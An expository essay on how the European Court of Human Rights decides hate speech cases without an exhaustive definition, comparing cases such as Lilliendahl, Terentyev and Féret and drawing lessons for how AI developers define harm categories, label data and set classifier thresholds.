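# Hate speech without a fixed definition: what the European Court of Human Rights' practice can tell AI developers about defining harmful content

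## What has the Court left undefined, and what does an AI developer have to define?

Hate speech is a loose name for expression that attacks people, or stirs up hatred against them, usually because of a trait such as race, religion or sexual orientation. European states punish some of it, and online platforms and AI developers try to detect and block it, but they share no definition. The European Court of Human Rights ("the Court") has ruled on such speech for decades without adopting an exhaustive definition. Its practice is relevant to AI developers, who must decide how much of a category of harmful content they need to define before anyone applies it.

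### What the Court does

The Court hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights ("the Convention"), which binds the member states of the Council of Europe. The Council is separate from the European Union. National courts, not the Court, try speakers under national law, and a person who loses there can complain to the Court about what the state did.

A speaker whom a state has fined or jailed for hate speech may complain to the Court that the punishment violated freedom of expression, and a target of hate speech may complain that the state did too little. The European Court of Human Rights' *Protection against hate speech* (2025), a case-law summary by the Court's Registry (its permanent staff, whose summaries do not bind the judges), includes a complaint of the second kind, *Beizaras and Levickas v. Lithuania* (2020). A photograph of two men kissing drew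 hateful comments on one of the men's Facebook page, including direct calls to violence. The authorities did not meaningfully investigate, and the Court found that Lithuania had discriminated against the men and denied them an effective remedy.

Article 10 of the Convention guarantees freedom of expression, including for ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Its second paragraph lets a state restrict that freedom if the restriction is set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, such as preventing crime or protecting the rights of others. Article 17 bars people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. The Court applies it only in extreme cases, and speech that falls under it loses the protection of Article 10.

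The Court also leaves national authorities some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation, in judging whether a restriction is needed. In *Belkacem v. Belgium* (2017), the Court explained that it is not its task to rule on what makes up the offence of inciting hatred, violence or discrimination. National courts interpret national law, and the Court then reviews whether their decision is compatible with Article 10 and rests on an acceptable assessment of the facts. The margin varies and is wider, for example, where the words incite violence against a person, an official or a section of the population. However wide the margin, the Court still reviews the decision and can find against the state.

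### Which definition is missing

The words "hate speech" do not appear in Article 10; the Court began using them later. According to *Мова ворожнечі* (2024), the Ukrainian edition of the European Court of Human Rights Registry's note on hate speech under that article, neither international human rights law nor scholarship has a clear universal definition of the term. The Court has not yet adopted an exhaustive definition either, and has treated the notion and its scope differently from case to case.

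The Court has identified many kinds of content that weigh against a speaker, such as language that dehumanises a group or glorifies terrorism, but it has not given an exhaustive list. It still uses the term "hate speech" without a fixed definition. In *Kaboğlu and Oran v. Turkey* (2018), for example, it found that some statements in ultra-nationalist newspaper articles attacking two men over a report on minority rights amounted to hate speech.

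The Court can work without a general definition of hate speech partly because it has to decide whether a state was entitled to punish a remark, or obliged to act against it, and it can often do so without settling what the term covers in general. It also expects national legislators to define each offence. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), criminal provisions on hate speech must define the offence clearly and precisely, since prosecutors could otherwise enforce them selectively. This is part of the legality requirement, under which a restriction must rest on a law clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids.

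Under the working description in the Registry's 2025 summary, a statement aimed at an individual or a group is "hate speech" if it serves to "spread, incite, promote or justify violence, hatred, or intolerance". The Registry uses this description only to introduce the case-law, and it works well enough for that. As a definition it would be very wide. It doesn't list protected characteristics (the traits an attack must target to count as hateful), so read literally it would cover hatred of a landlord or a football referee. It also doesn't explain what "intolerance" means.

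Other Council of Europe bodies have defined hate speech. Their recommendations do not bind states, but the Council of Europe's *Background Document* (2020), prepared for the experts who drafted the most recent recommendation, describes such texts as important sources for the Court in developing its case-law. *Sanchez v. France* (2023) concerned a politician convicted over comments that other people had left on his Facebook wall. In its judgment, the Court set out several international texts on hate speech before making its own assessment.

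The oldest of the three main definitions is in the Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (97) 20* (1997). It uses the same four verbs (spread, incite, promote, justify) but applies them to "racial hatred, xenophobia, anti-Semitism or other forms of hatred based on intolerance". Its examples concern nationalism, minorities and migrants. It doesn't mention sex, disability or sexual orientation, though "other forms of hatred" could be argued to cover them.

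The European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI, 2016), which monitors racism for the Council of Europe, defines hate speech much more broadly in its General Policy Recommendation No. 15. Its definition covers insult, harassment, negative stereotyping and stigmatisation as well as incitement, and its list of characteristics is expressly open-ended. It excludes satire and other expression that merely offends. The recommendation's glossary of 35 terms explains "hatred" and "vilification" but not "insult", "harassment" or "threat". The glossary defines incitement as statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence, but the recommendation's commentary accepts a clear intention to bring about such acts as an alternative to that risk.

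The third definition is in the Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), the text of Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16. It covers expression that incites, promotes, spreads or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people, or that "denigrates" them, because of their real or attributed characteristics. The list of characteristics is open-ended, introduced by "such as", and includes disability, gender identity and sexual orientation. Although the recommendation is not binding, Bulgaria reserved the right not to comply with the chapter that contains the definition, because the term "gender identity" is incompatible with its legal order following a ruling of its Constitutional Court.

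The invented comment "Deaf people are too stupid to vote" is hate speech under ECRI's definition, because it is a negative stereotype about a group with a listed characteristic. It is very probably hate speech under the 2022 definition too, as denigration. Whether the 1997 text covers it is doubtful, because disability is not on the list and contempt may fall short of hatred. The Registry's working description gives no firm answer either, because the answer depends on what "intolerance" means.

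A broad definition also need not lead to broad punishment. The 2022 recommendation distinguishes three kinds of expression: expression that criminal law prohibits, expression that only civil or administrative law covers, and offensive expression that the state may not restrict but should answer by other means, such as education or counter-speech. The remark about deaf voters could meet the definition and still not be prosecuted. Readers who compare definitions therefore learn little from their breadth until they know the consequences.

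### Fixed definitions and open standards

A fixed definition, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, is a text that states in advance which features put something in a category. Drivers can check their speed against the limit, and a camera can enforce it by measuring speed alone. But the limit makes it an offence to drive at 55 on an empty road at dawn, and lawful to drive at 48 past a school in fog. An open standard, such as "drive with due care", is a general test whose meaning people work out when they apply it. Under that standard, driving at 48 past the school in fog can be an offence. But a driver may learn only afterwards, from a judge, what due care required that morning, and two judges may disagree.

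Most legal systems use both precise rules and open standards, and few texts are purely one or the other. The Court accepts this even for laws that restrict speech. According to its guide on Article 10, certainty is desirable but can bring excessive rigidity, and many laws are inevitably vague to some degree, so courts must settle the doubts. The 2022 recommendation is also a mixture. It defines hate speech and asks states to define clearly which expressions are crimes, but its test for severity is an open standard, with eight factors to consider together and no formula for combining them.

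### From a concern to a decision

An AI developer may want to classify what users ask a model to write, what the model answers, or what people post on a service that uses the developer's tools. In each case, the developer starts with a concern, such as people using the technology to abuse minorities, and usually has to go through several steps to reach a decision about a particular item.

The developer first draws up a harm taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harmful content its systems should recognise, which might include hate, harassment and threats. It then writes a category policy for each kind, stating what belongs there, with exceptions and examples. For the comment about deaf voters, the developer has to decide in the hate policy whether disability is a protected characteristic and whether a slur on a group's intelligence is enough to count as hate. The policy should also cover a deaf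 campaigner who quotes the comment to complain about it.

Labelling guidelines turn the policy into instructions for the people who label examples. They cover practical problems, such as what to do when two categories fit or when the labeller does not recognise a slang word. The labellers then label the examples, often many thousands. The developer uses some to train a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category, and holds others back to test it.

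For each new item, the classifier typically produces a score, for example between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for items that more closely resemble what the labellers marked as hateful. The developer has to choose a threshold above which the system acts. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 comments are hateful under the policy. With a threshold of 0.9, the system might flag 30 comments, 28 of them correctly, and miss the other 22 hateful ones. A threshold of 0.5 might catch 45 of the 50 but also flag 45 innocent comments. The developer can't determine the better threshold from a definition of hate speech alone. The choice depends on whether a missed insult or a wrongly blocked comment does more damage, which in turn depends on the action the system takes in the last step: refusing a request, removing a post, showing a warning, or passing the item to a person.

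Some developers shorten this chain with a policy-reading classifier, a language model that receives the category policy and each item, then reasons from the policy to a label. Labelled examples are then used mainly to test the system, and the policy's wording directly affects every decision.

A definition can be fixed at some of these steps and open at others:

| Step | Fixed in advance | Left open |
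|---|---|---|
| Harm taxonomy | A closed list of categories | A residual category for harms that nobody foresaw |
| Category policy | A complete list of protected characteristics | "Such as" before the list, or an instruction to weigh the context |
| Labelling guidelines | A rule for each known puzzle, such as quoted slurs | An instruction to use judgement and record doubts |
| Labelled examples | One final label for each item | Several labels where labellers disagree |
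| Classifier score | A calculation that training has settled | A fresh reading of the policy's open terms for each item |
| Threshold | One number for all uses | A middle band in which a person decides |
| Action | Automatic removal or refusal | A choice of responses according to severity |

A definition that is open at the top of this table tends to become fixed by the bottom. A developer may write a policy that tells labellers to consider the context, and they may do so conscientiously. But if they mark nearly every remark about a group's intelligence as hateful, a classifier trained on their labels will probably do the same. In effect, the developer then has a fairly fixed rule that nobody wrote down and no user can read. A precise policy can become less fixed in practice when labellers have to improvise on cases its author didn't foresee.

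The later steps allow more responses than a single yes-or-no label suggests. The 2022 recommendation asks states to make internet intermediaries remove prohibited hate speech without delay, but says intermediaries should refer unclear and complex cases to competent bodies for assessment. Meanwhile, they may take provisional measures such as making the content less prominent or adding context to it. A developer could handle the middle band of scores similarly if it has people to send the items to.

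The Court does not have to set a threshold. It receives a dispute after national courts have dealt with it, and it reviews what they did under a law that had to be clear beforehand. A developer both writes the rule and applies it, often within a second and without hearing from anyone. Writing the rule makes the developer more like a legislator than a Strasbourg judge, though it faces some of the same difficulties as judges when it applies the rule to a doubtful comment. Can it leave its harm categories as open as the Court has left hate speech, or does it need fixed definitions for its classifiers to work?

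## How does the Court decide a hate speech case without a definition?

In place of a definition, the Court has a set order of questions. When someone complains that a state has punished them for something they said, it asks:

1. Does Article 17 exclude the speech from protection altogether?
2. Was the restriction "prescribed by law"?
3. Did it have a legitimate aim?
4. Was it necessary in a democratic society?

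If Article 17 does not apply, the state has to succeed on all three remaining questions. A conviction under a law that is too vague therefore violates the Convention, even if the remark was vile. According to the Court's guide on Article 10, most cases are decided on necessity, and the Court weighs context mostly at that stage.

### A comment below a news article

In *Lilliendahl v. Iceland* (2020), a short decision, the European Court of Human Rights answered all four questions about one online comment. In April 2015 the council of Hafnarfjörður, an Icelandic town, decided to strengthen teaching and counselling about lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in schools, with help from the national LGBT association, Samtökin '78. Listeners phoned a radio show to argue about the plan. One of the plan's initiators complained in an online news article that the host had let callers voice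 prejudice and hate speech unchallenged, and asked to come on the show.

Carl Jóhann Lilliendahl, a man in his late sixties, replied in the comments below the article. He called homosexuality *kynvilla* and homosexual people *kynvillingar*, which literally mean "sexual deviation" and "sexual deviants". He twice expressed disgust and objected to indoctrinating children with how such people copulate, using a verb that Icelanders apply mainly to animals.

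Samtökin '78 reported him to the police under Article 233 (a) of the Icelandic Penal Code, which applies to anyone who "publicly mocks, defames, denigrates or threatens a person or group of persons" because of nationality, colour, race, religion, sexual orientation or gender identity. The penalty is a fine or up to two years in prison.

A police prosecutor dismissed the case in September 2015. Two months later the Director of Public Prosecutions reversed that decision and ordered an investigation. The Reykjavík District Court acquitted Lilliendahl in April 2017. In December 2017 the Supreme Court convicted him, with one of its three judges dissenting, and fined him 100,000 krónur, then about 800 euros. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

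### Does Article 17 exclude the speech?

Article 17 comes first because it can end a case before any weighing begins. The Court asks whether the speaker sought to stir up hatred or violence, and whether he tried to use the Convention to destroy other people's rights. In freedom of expression cases, it applies Article 17 only if this is "immediately clear". If Article 17 applies, the speaker can't argue that the penalty was too heavy or that hardly anyone heard the remark.

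In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), for instance, the Court rejected the complaint of a man who had questioned the reality, extent and seriousness of the Holocaust. It found that he was trying to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and to accuse the victims of falsifying history.

The answer was less clear in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015). A Swiss court had convicted a Turkish politician for saying publicly in Switzerland that the massacres and deportations of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 onwards were not genocide. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, found that the question under Article 17 overlapped with whether the conviction was necessary, so it considered the two together. The order of the questions is therefore a little less rigid than it looks. The Grand Chamber held by a majority that Switzerland had violated Article 10, according to the European Court of Human Rights'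 press release *The Court delivers its Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Perinçek* (2015).

Lilliendahl also passed this first test. The Court called his comment "highly prejudicial" but did not find it immediately clear that he had aimed to incite violence and hatred or to destroy anyone's rights.

The Court then asked whether the comment was hate speech at all, which the four questions do not strictly require. It described two categories in its case-law. The gravest hate speech falls under Article 17. "Less grave" hate speech keeps the protection of Article 10, but states may restrict it. "Less grave" is relative, since this category includes explicit calls for violence. It also includes attacks that insult, ridicule or slander a group without calling for any crime. For these, the Court looks at what the speaker said and how he delivered it.

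The speaker's position and audience had mattered a good deal in two earlier cases. In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), the speaker was a party chairman with a wide audience during an election campaign. In *Vejdeland and Others v. Sweden* (2012), the speakers had left leaflets in school pupils' lockers. Lilliendahl was an ordinary member of the public with no prominent platform, and he had not addressed his comment to children or any other vulnerable group. The Court acknowledged this but still put his comment in the "less grave" category of hate speech, because the two derogatory words, together with the disgust he expressed, promoted intolerance and detestation of homosexual people.

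The Court called the comment hate speech but added that this was relevant, not conclusive. Iceland could still have lost on any of the three remaining questions.

### Was the restriction prescribed by law?

To meet the legality requirement, a state needs a law that people can find and whose consequences they can foresee to a reasonable degree, with legal advice if necessary. The Court does not require certainty. According to its guide on Article 10, a law is not too vague merely because borderline cases are doubtful, it has more than one possible reading, or a court is applying it for the first time.

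The Court demands more or less precision from a law depending on its subject and the people it applies to. It expects professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their work. But in *Alexandru Pătraşcu v. Romania* (2025), it held that a law has to be "particularly precise" if it makes private individuals liable for comments other people leave on their internet accounts.

The Court repeated in *Savva Terentyev v. Russia* (2018), a hate speech case, that criminal offences must be defined clearly and precisely. National courts must also interpret such offences narrowly, according to the Registry's note on hate speech.

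The applicant in *Altuğ Taner Akçam v. Turkey* (2011) was a history professor who wrote about the events of 1915. He had faced several criminal investigations under Article 301 of the Turkish Criminal Code, which made it an offence to denigrate Turkish identity. The authorities had discontinued all of them, but the Court found a real risk that prosecutors would pursue him again for unwelcome opinions, and it treated that risk as an interference with his freedom of expression.

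The Court then held that Article 301, as the Turkish authorities interpreted it, was too broad and vague for people to foresee how it would apply. The legislature had added safeguards, but the number of investigations showed that prosecutors could easily target any opinion that people found offensive, shocking or disturbing. The Court could therefore find a violation without deciding whether anything Akçam had written was hateful.

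In *Akçam*, the law's interpretation was as much at fault as its text, and the Court generally considers the two together. It does not review laws in the abstract. In *Perinçek*, the Swiss offence covered denial of "a genocide" without naming any, and a Swiss court had acquitted the defendants in an earlier case about the same events. But Perinçek knew that one chamber of the Swiss parliament had recognised the events as genocide, and the Court found that he could reasonably have foreseen a prosecution. A speaker who knew less might have had a stronger argument that the prosecution was unforeseeable.

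The Court sometimes doubts whether a law is good enough to meet the legality requirement but leaves the question undecided. According to the Registry's note, it did this in *Ete v. Türkiye* (2022) and several earlier cases, preferring to decide whether the interference was necessary. The legality requirement is therefore somewhat less strict for governments than *Akçam* alone would suggest.

Even so, the requirement and the rule in *Belkacem* that national law sets the elements of the offence together explain much of how the Court manages without a definition. The Court can leave "hate speech" undefined because a national text has already defined an offence by the time a criminal conviction reaches Strasbourg, whereas an AI developer has no such text to rely on unless it writes one.

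The words "hate speech" don't appear in Iceland's Article 233 (a). Iceland's Supreme Court took the term, which the European Court has left undefined, from the provision's drafting history and the international instruments that inspired it, and used it as a threshold of severity. On its reading, a mocking or denigrating remark is criminal only if it conveys so much disgust, antipathy, contempt or condemnation that it amounts to hate speech. The Supreme Court thought this was clear and foreseeable to the public, and the European Court agreed in a few lines.

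The Icelandic judges disagreed about this. The District Court thought the comment fell below the threshold. So did the dissenting Supreme Court judge, who pointed out that Lilliendahl had neither called for violence nor accused anyone of a crime, and had not particularly forced his views on anyone. The Supreme Court majority thought the slurs were undoubtedly disparaging and that his expression of disgust made them worse.

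The judges also differed about intent. The District Court found no proof that Lilliendahl had meant to violate the provision. The Supreme Court required only that he had meant to post the comment, since it assessed objectively whether the words were denigrating, without regard to the motives he claimed. The police prosecutor's reasons for dropping the case do not appear in the decision, so the prosecutor may have had a different objection.

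All these people were applying one written definition with a closed list of characteristics. The list showed that sexual orientation counts, but it could not establish how much contempt is too much. The Court did not see this as an obstacle, because foreseeability requires only that a speaker could see the risk of a conviction, not that judges agree. Someone who publishes two slurs about a group that the provision names can probably see that risk.

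### Did it have a legitimate aim?

Whether a restriction pursues a legitimate aim seldom decides a case, because the aims listed in Article 10 are broad and a state needs only one of them. In hate speech cases, governments usually cite the rights of others, national security, public order and safety, or the prevention of crime. The Court accepted that Lilliendahl's conviction pursued the aim of protecting the rights of others, meaning the right of homosexual people to respect for their private life and to equal enjoyment of human rights.

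The Court rejects aims for which a government has no evidence. In *Perinçek*, Switzerland argued that the conviction served to prevent disorder. It could point only to two opposing rallies held about a year before the speeches, with no sign of clashes at either. The Court rejected that aim but accepted another, protecting the dignity of the Armenian victims and their descendants.

The choice of aim matters because the restriction has to be necessary for the aim the Court has accepted. A government that wants to prevent riots should be able to show some danger of riots. If it wants to protect a minority's dignity, the question is how badly the words affected that minority. The Court has held repeatedly since *Sürek v. Turkey (no. 4)* (1999) that a state may not keep a speaker's views from the public in the name of national security or the prevention of crime if he has not incited violence.

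### Was it necessary in a democratic society?

For a restriction to be "necessary" and not just useful, the state has to show a pressing social need for it, it has to be proportionate to its aim, and the national authorities must have given relevant and sufficient reasons for it. The Court also considers the severity of the penalty.

The Court gives strong protection to speech on matters of public interest, and normally none to speech that promotes or justifies violence, hatred or intolerance. These two starting points settle the easy cases, but they are less helpful when a politician campaigns for lower immigration, a matter of public interest, by describing immigrants as criminals. In *Perinçek* the Grand Chamber collected the factors it had used in such cases.

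One factor is whether the speaker made the statement against a tense political or social background. For example, the Court has been more willing to accept restrictions on speech in south-east Turkey during the armed clashes of the 1980s and 1990s, and in Lithuania shortly after independence, when relations with national minorities were strained.

Another factor is whether the statement, fairly read in its context, directly or indirectly calls for violence, or justifies violence, hatred or intolerance. The Court is particularly wary of sweeping attacks on whole ethnic or religious groups. Context can also show that a text is acceptable even if it looks bad in isolation. In *National Youth Council of Moldova v. the Republic of Moldova* (2024), included in the Registry's 2025 summary, local authorities had refused to allow a poster because its cartoons showed Roma and disabled people in a bad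 light. The poster was satirical and belonged to a campaign against discrimination. The Court found its anti-discrimination message clear and ruled against Moldova.

The Court also considers how the speaker made the statement and whether it could directly or indirectly lead to harm. Military-style marches through Hungarian villages with large Roma populations had sinister overtones because of the country's history. A man who peacefully held a flag beside a rally had little or no effect on it. In *Gündüz v. Turkey* (2003), the applicant spoke in a television debate that deliberately included opposing views, which reduced the damage his words could do.

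None of these factors settles a case alone. In *Karataş v. Turkey* (1999), the security situation would have counted in the state's favour, but the applicant had published poetry, which reaches fewer people than the mass media, and the Court found the interference unjustified. In *Perinçek*, the Court described its approach as "highly context-specific" and said that the interplay of the factors had decided the earlier cases. It did not rank or weight the factors, so a lawyer can use them to work out what to argue about but not to calculate a result.

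In *Perinçek* the Court had to balance the politician's freedom of expression against the Armenians' right to respect for their private life. It therefore also considered, among other things, how far European states agreed that such statements should be criminal, how the Swiss courts had justified the conviction, and how severe the interference was. He had spoken as a politician on a long-standing public controversy, which counted in his favour despite his strong language.

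### When the target complains

When the targets of the speech bring the case, they usually rely on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. An insult to a named person can plainly affect that person's private life, but when a remark is about a whole people, the Court first has to decide whether it affects individual members enough for Article 8 to apply.

In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012) the Court held that negative stereotyping of a group can affect its members' private life when it reaches "a certain level". It did not say how to recognise that level, but it supplied a list of factors in *Budinova and Chaprazov v. Bulgaria* (2021). Two Roma applicants had sued Volen Siderov, chairman of the Ataka party, over a long series of remarks about "Gypsy terror" and a "genocide" of Bulgarians. The first Bulgarian court to hear the claim dismissed it, finding that he had only called for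 Roma to obey the law and pay their bills like everybody else.

| Factor | What the Court considers | What it found in *Budinova and Chaprazov* |
|---|---|---|
| The group | Its size and homogeneity, its vulnerability, any history of stigma, its position in society | Roma are a disadvantaged and vulnerable minority in need of special protection |
| The content | How far the remarks stereotype the group as a whole, and what the stereotype is | Siderov portrayed Roma as immoral parasites who terrorised the majority and wanted to take over the country |
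| The form and reach | The channel and context, the size of the audience, the speaker's status, the effect on the core of the group's identity and dignity | He used television, radio, speeches and a book, and led a rising party |

The list is not exhaustive, and the political and social climate may also matter. Again, no factor always takes precedence over the others. Once the Court has decided that Article 8 applies, it still has to weigh private life against the speaker's freedom of expression, using the factors from *Perinçek*. The two lists overlap a good deal, since both include the manner of the statement and its setting.

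As the Court noted, all the factors in *Budinova and Chaprazov* pointed the same way. The judgment is therefore of limited help when the factors conflict, such as when millions of people hear a mild stereotype or a little-known person posts a vicious one to a dozen followers.

In the European Court of Human Rights case *Budinova and Isaev v. Bulgaria* (2026), the speaker was Valeri Simeonov, the leader of another nationalist party. He had told parliament that part of the "Gypsy ethnic group" had become "brazen, arrogant and brutalised humanoids". He offered more of a defence, insisting that he meant only the lawbreakers and was speaking as a member of parliament on issues of public concern.

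The first-instance court examined the two speeches passage by passage and held that some of the generalisations were harassment. It reasoned that any Roma person could feel affected by them, even though Simeonov had not spoken of all Roma, and ordered him to refrain from such conduct. Higher courts overturned that ruling. The Court found that the statements had reached the required level, given the group concerned, their content, form and reach, and Simeonov's position. It held that Bulgaria had violated the Convention because its courts had not balanced the competing rights.

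On the same day, the Court used the same factors in *Asen Asenov v. Bulgaria* (2026), a judgment about a party leader's statements and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court. The Court had drawn up this list of factors in 2021, and reusing it gives national judges something to follow, although the list doesn't define hate speech.

### How closely the Court checks

The Court usually doesn't weigh all these factors from scratch. It explained in *Lilliendahl* that it needs strong reasons to substitute its own view for that of independent national courts when they have examined the facts carefully, applied the Convention's standards and balanced the interests adequately. This deference is an application of the margin of appreciation, and it can determine the outcome of a case.

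Iceland's Supreme Court had given the Court detailed reasoning to review. It acknowledged that Lilliendahl had joined an already heated public discussion on an important subject, the schooling of children. It also accepted that speech cannot be restricted merely for being insulting or hurtful. But it found his comment "serious, severely hurtful and prejudicial", and thought he could have opposed the teaching plan without such language. His words had little to do with the council's decision, and children might well have read them.

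The Court found these reasons relevant and sufficient. It noted that Lilliendahl had received a modest fine, although the law allowed up to two years in prison, and that discrimination based on sexual orientation is as serious as discrimination based on race. It concluded that the Supreme Court's assessment of the comment was "not manifestly unreasonable" and unanimously declared the complaint inadmissible.

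"Not manifestly unreasonable" is a modest endorsement. Several of the *Perinçek* factors favoured Lilliendahl: he had not called for violence, he had no prominent platform, and the debate, though heated, was about a school programme. The Registry's 2025 summary describes criminal penalties for hate speech as a last resort, yet the Court did not discuss whether a civil remedy would have been enough. A court deciding the case afresh could reasonably have acquitted him, as the District Court did.

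National courts lose this deference when they do not weigh the competing rights. Bulgaria's courts had played down the discriminatory side of Siderov's remarks, and the Court found a violation. In *Nepomnyashchiy and Others v. Russia* (2023), Russian courts had refused to protect people against politicians' homophobic statements because homosexuals were not a "social group" under the law, and the Court found a violation there too. In *Aksu*, by contrast, Turkish courts had carefully balanced the rights of a Roma man against those of the publishers of an academic book and two dictionaries. The Court accepted that the passages affected his private life but found no violation.

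In many of these cases, the Court is mainly judging how well another court has reasoned. It held that Iceland was allowed to convict Lilliendahl, not that it had to, and it might well have accepted a carefully reasoned acquittal. Two countries could treat the same comment differently and both comply with the Convention. Deference to national courts can explain such differences, but differences in the Court's own approach are harder to excuse. Sottiaux argues in *Conflicting Conceptions of Hate Speech in the ECtHR's Case Law* that the Court applies two conflicting tests to the same types of speech.

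## Has deciding case by case given consistent results?

A court that weighs context will reach different results in different cases, so differing outcomes alone do not prove that it is inconsistent. A more revealing test is whether the Court makes states prove the same things each time. Sottiaux, a professor of constitutional law at Leuven, argued in 2022 that it does not. He begins with two online comments, Lilliendahl's and one by a Russian blogger about burning police officers. National courts punished both men for hate speech. The Court sided with Iceland but against Russia, although the Russian comment was much more violent.

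### Terentyev and the "infidel cops"

The Russian comment led to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Savva Terentyev v. Russia* (2018). In February 2007, during a regional election campaign, police searched the office of an opposition newspaper in Syktyvkar, in northern Russia, and took its hard disks. Savva Terentyev, a blogger, read about the search and left a comment on an acquaintance's blog. He called police officers pigs and hoodlums, and wrote that it would be great if every Russian city had an oven on its main square, "like at Auschwitz", where the people would burn "infidel cops" twice a day.

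Terentyev deleted the comment a month later, on the day police searched his home. At his trial he said he had exaggerated to make the point that bad officers deserved severe punishment. Three police officers testified that they had read the comment as an attack on all police, while another witness had not taken it seriously. Experts appointed by the trial court concluded that Terentyev had called for the officers' physical extermination. The court convicted him of inciting hatred against the police as a "social group" and gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence.

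The European Court found that Russia had violated Terentyev's freedom of expression. It read his passage about ovens as a "provocative metaphor" for ridding the police of corrupt and abusive officers (Voorhoof 2018, *Case Law, Strasbourg*). He had attacked the police as an institution, not any identifiable officer, and the police should be especially tolerant of offensive speech because they are part of the state's security forces. Russia could have punished him only if his words were likely to provoke imminent unlawful acts against officers and expose them to a real risk of violence.

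The Court did not ask Iceland to show any such risk. According to Sottiaux, the circumstances were otherwise very similar: both speakers were unknown, neither was likely to attract wide attention, and neither had addressed children or another vulnerable audience. He also describes both sentences as relatively mild, which is less convincing, since Terentyev's one-year suspended prison sentence was much heavier than Lilliendahl's fine. But the penalty only helps to show whether a restriction was proportionate, and can't explain why the Court called Lilliendahl's comment hate speech and Terentyev's a metaphor.

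### What a state has to show

Sottiaux explains the difference by distinguishing three tests in the Court's case-law. Under the "bad tendency" test, a state has to show only that the words tend to arouse hatred or hostility towards a group, not that anyone was likely to act on them or that the speaker wanted anyone to. The name comes from a doctrine that American courts used in the early twentieth century to justify punishing left-wing and anti-war propaganda.

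Sottiaux traces the Court's version to *Féret v. Belgium* (2009) and a similar French case. During an election campaign, Féret, the chairman of a far-right party, had distributed leaflets containing objections to a centre for asylum seekers, complaints about public money spent on foreigners, and slogans such as "Stop the Islamization of Belgium". The Belgian courts convicted him and barred him from political office for ten years.

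The Court upheld the conviction. It held that such language was bound to arouse distrust, rejection or hatred of foreigners, "particularly among the less informed members of the public", and that racist statements do more damage during an election campaign. It also introduced the principle, later applied to Lilliendahl, that insulting or ridiculing a group can be enough to justify restricting speech, even without any call for a crime. Three judges dissented. One of them, András Sajó, wrote that the majority treated people as "nitwits" who could not reply to an argument.

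The Court relied on *Féret* in *Vejdeland and Others v. Sweden* (2012). In December 2004 seven people entered a Swedish upper secondary school and put about a hundred leaflets in or on the pupils' lockers, until the principal made them leave. The leaflets described homosexuality as a "deviant sexual proclivity" that harmed society, blamed homosexuals' promiscuity for the spread of HIV, and accused their organisations of playing down paedophilia. Four of the seven later complained to the Court, saying they had wanted to start a debate about the lack of objectivity in Swedish schools.

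A district court convicted the four and sent two of them to prison for two months. An appeal court acquitted them. The Supreme Court convicted them again, by three votes to two, but imposed lighter sentences. Three received suspended sentences and fines of roughly 200 to 2,000 euros, and the fourth received probation. The European Court unanimously found no violation. It accepted that the leaflets did not encourage anyone to commit hateful acts, but held that their "serious and prejudicial allegations" were enough. According to ECHR Blog's *Anti-Gay Speech Judgment* (2012), the pupils' impressionable age, the school setting and the modest sentences also counted heavily.

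The seven judges agreed unanimously that Sweden should win but not on what it had needed to show, and five of them added separate opinions. Judges Spielmann and Nussberger thought the requirement to avoid "unwarrantably offensive" statements was too vague, though they accepted that homophobic bullying in schools could justify a restriction. Judge Zupančič agreed with the result because the pupils had been a captive audience, but suspected that the Court had overestimated the importance of the words. Judges Yudkivska and Villiger (2012), in their *Joint concurring opinion*, thought that such accusations could prompt aggression against homosexual people.

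Sottiaux's second test, incitement, requires a state to show that the words incited people to unlawful action, given their content, their context and the speaker's intention. This test does not always favour the speaker. In *Sürek v. Turkey (no. 1)* (1999), a weekly had printed two readers' letters that accused the Turkish army of massacring Kurds and called its soldiers hired killers. The Court found a clear intention to stigmatise the other side, described the letters as an appeal to "bloody revenge" published when the security situation was very tense, and ruled for Turkey.

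The Court ruled for Terentyev largely because it asked whether violence was imminent. But it does not always require imminence. In *Kilin v. Russia* (2021), a man had used a social network to share a clip and a song that called for violence against Azerbaijanis and other non-Russians. There was no sign of imminent trouble, but the Court said this was not decisive because the Russian courts had clearly shown that he wanted to stir up hatred. They had considered his nationalist interests and, more questionably, his silence during the criminal proceedings.

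The third test is intimidation. The Court developed it in cases that targets of abuse brought under Article 8 and Article 14, the Convention's ban on discrimination. The state has to show it gave people an effective remedy against serious verbal assaults, or against threats that made them reasonably fear violence. In *R.B. v. Hungary*, during a period of anti-Roma marches, people shouted at a Roma woman in front of her child that they would "build a house out of Roma blood". The Court found that Hungary should have given her an appropriate legal remedy. Sottiaux also places *Beizaras and Levickas* under this test, because the hateful comments below the two men's photograph were aimed at them personally.

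The intimidation test protects the person under attack, so it doesn't conflict with the other two. The bad tendency and incitement tests both concern what an audience might come to think or do, and a state that would easily satisfy the bad tendency test may fail the incitement test.

### Does the target explain the difference?

Lilliendahl insulted a minority with a long history of persecution, while Terentyev insulted the police. In *Commentary on the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights*, Mizerski describes *Savva Terentyev* as the Court's first extensive discussion of whom hate speech law should protect. He understands the Court to have found that police officers have no permanent features that make them particularly vulnerable, and he agrees. This is a good reason to treat the two comments differently, because officers can leave the police and have the state's backing while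 they serve.

Sottiaux accepts that the target matters but thinks its importance is easy to overestimate in this comparison, because Iceland is among the countries most accepting of LGBT people and one man's comment posed no real danger to them. This reply works only if danger is all that counts, but the Court was also protecting homosexual people's dignity, which a comment can injure even in a tolerant country.

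His argument is stronger when it covers more cases. In *Atamanchuk v. Russia* (2020), a journalist and politician had written that non-Russians would "burn, slaughter, rape, rob and enslave". The Court upheld his conviction using the principle from *Féret*, and one of the judges who agreed with the result said that the articles could not be read as a call for hatred, violence or intolerance. Fifteen months later, in *Kilin*, the Court examined intention and probable effect at length. Both speakers were Russians who had attacked ethnic minorities, and both lost, so the difference in the Court's reasoning can't be due to the target.

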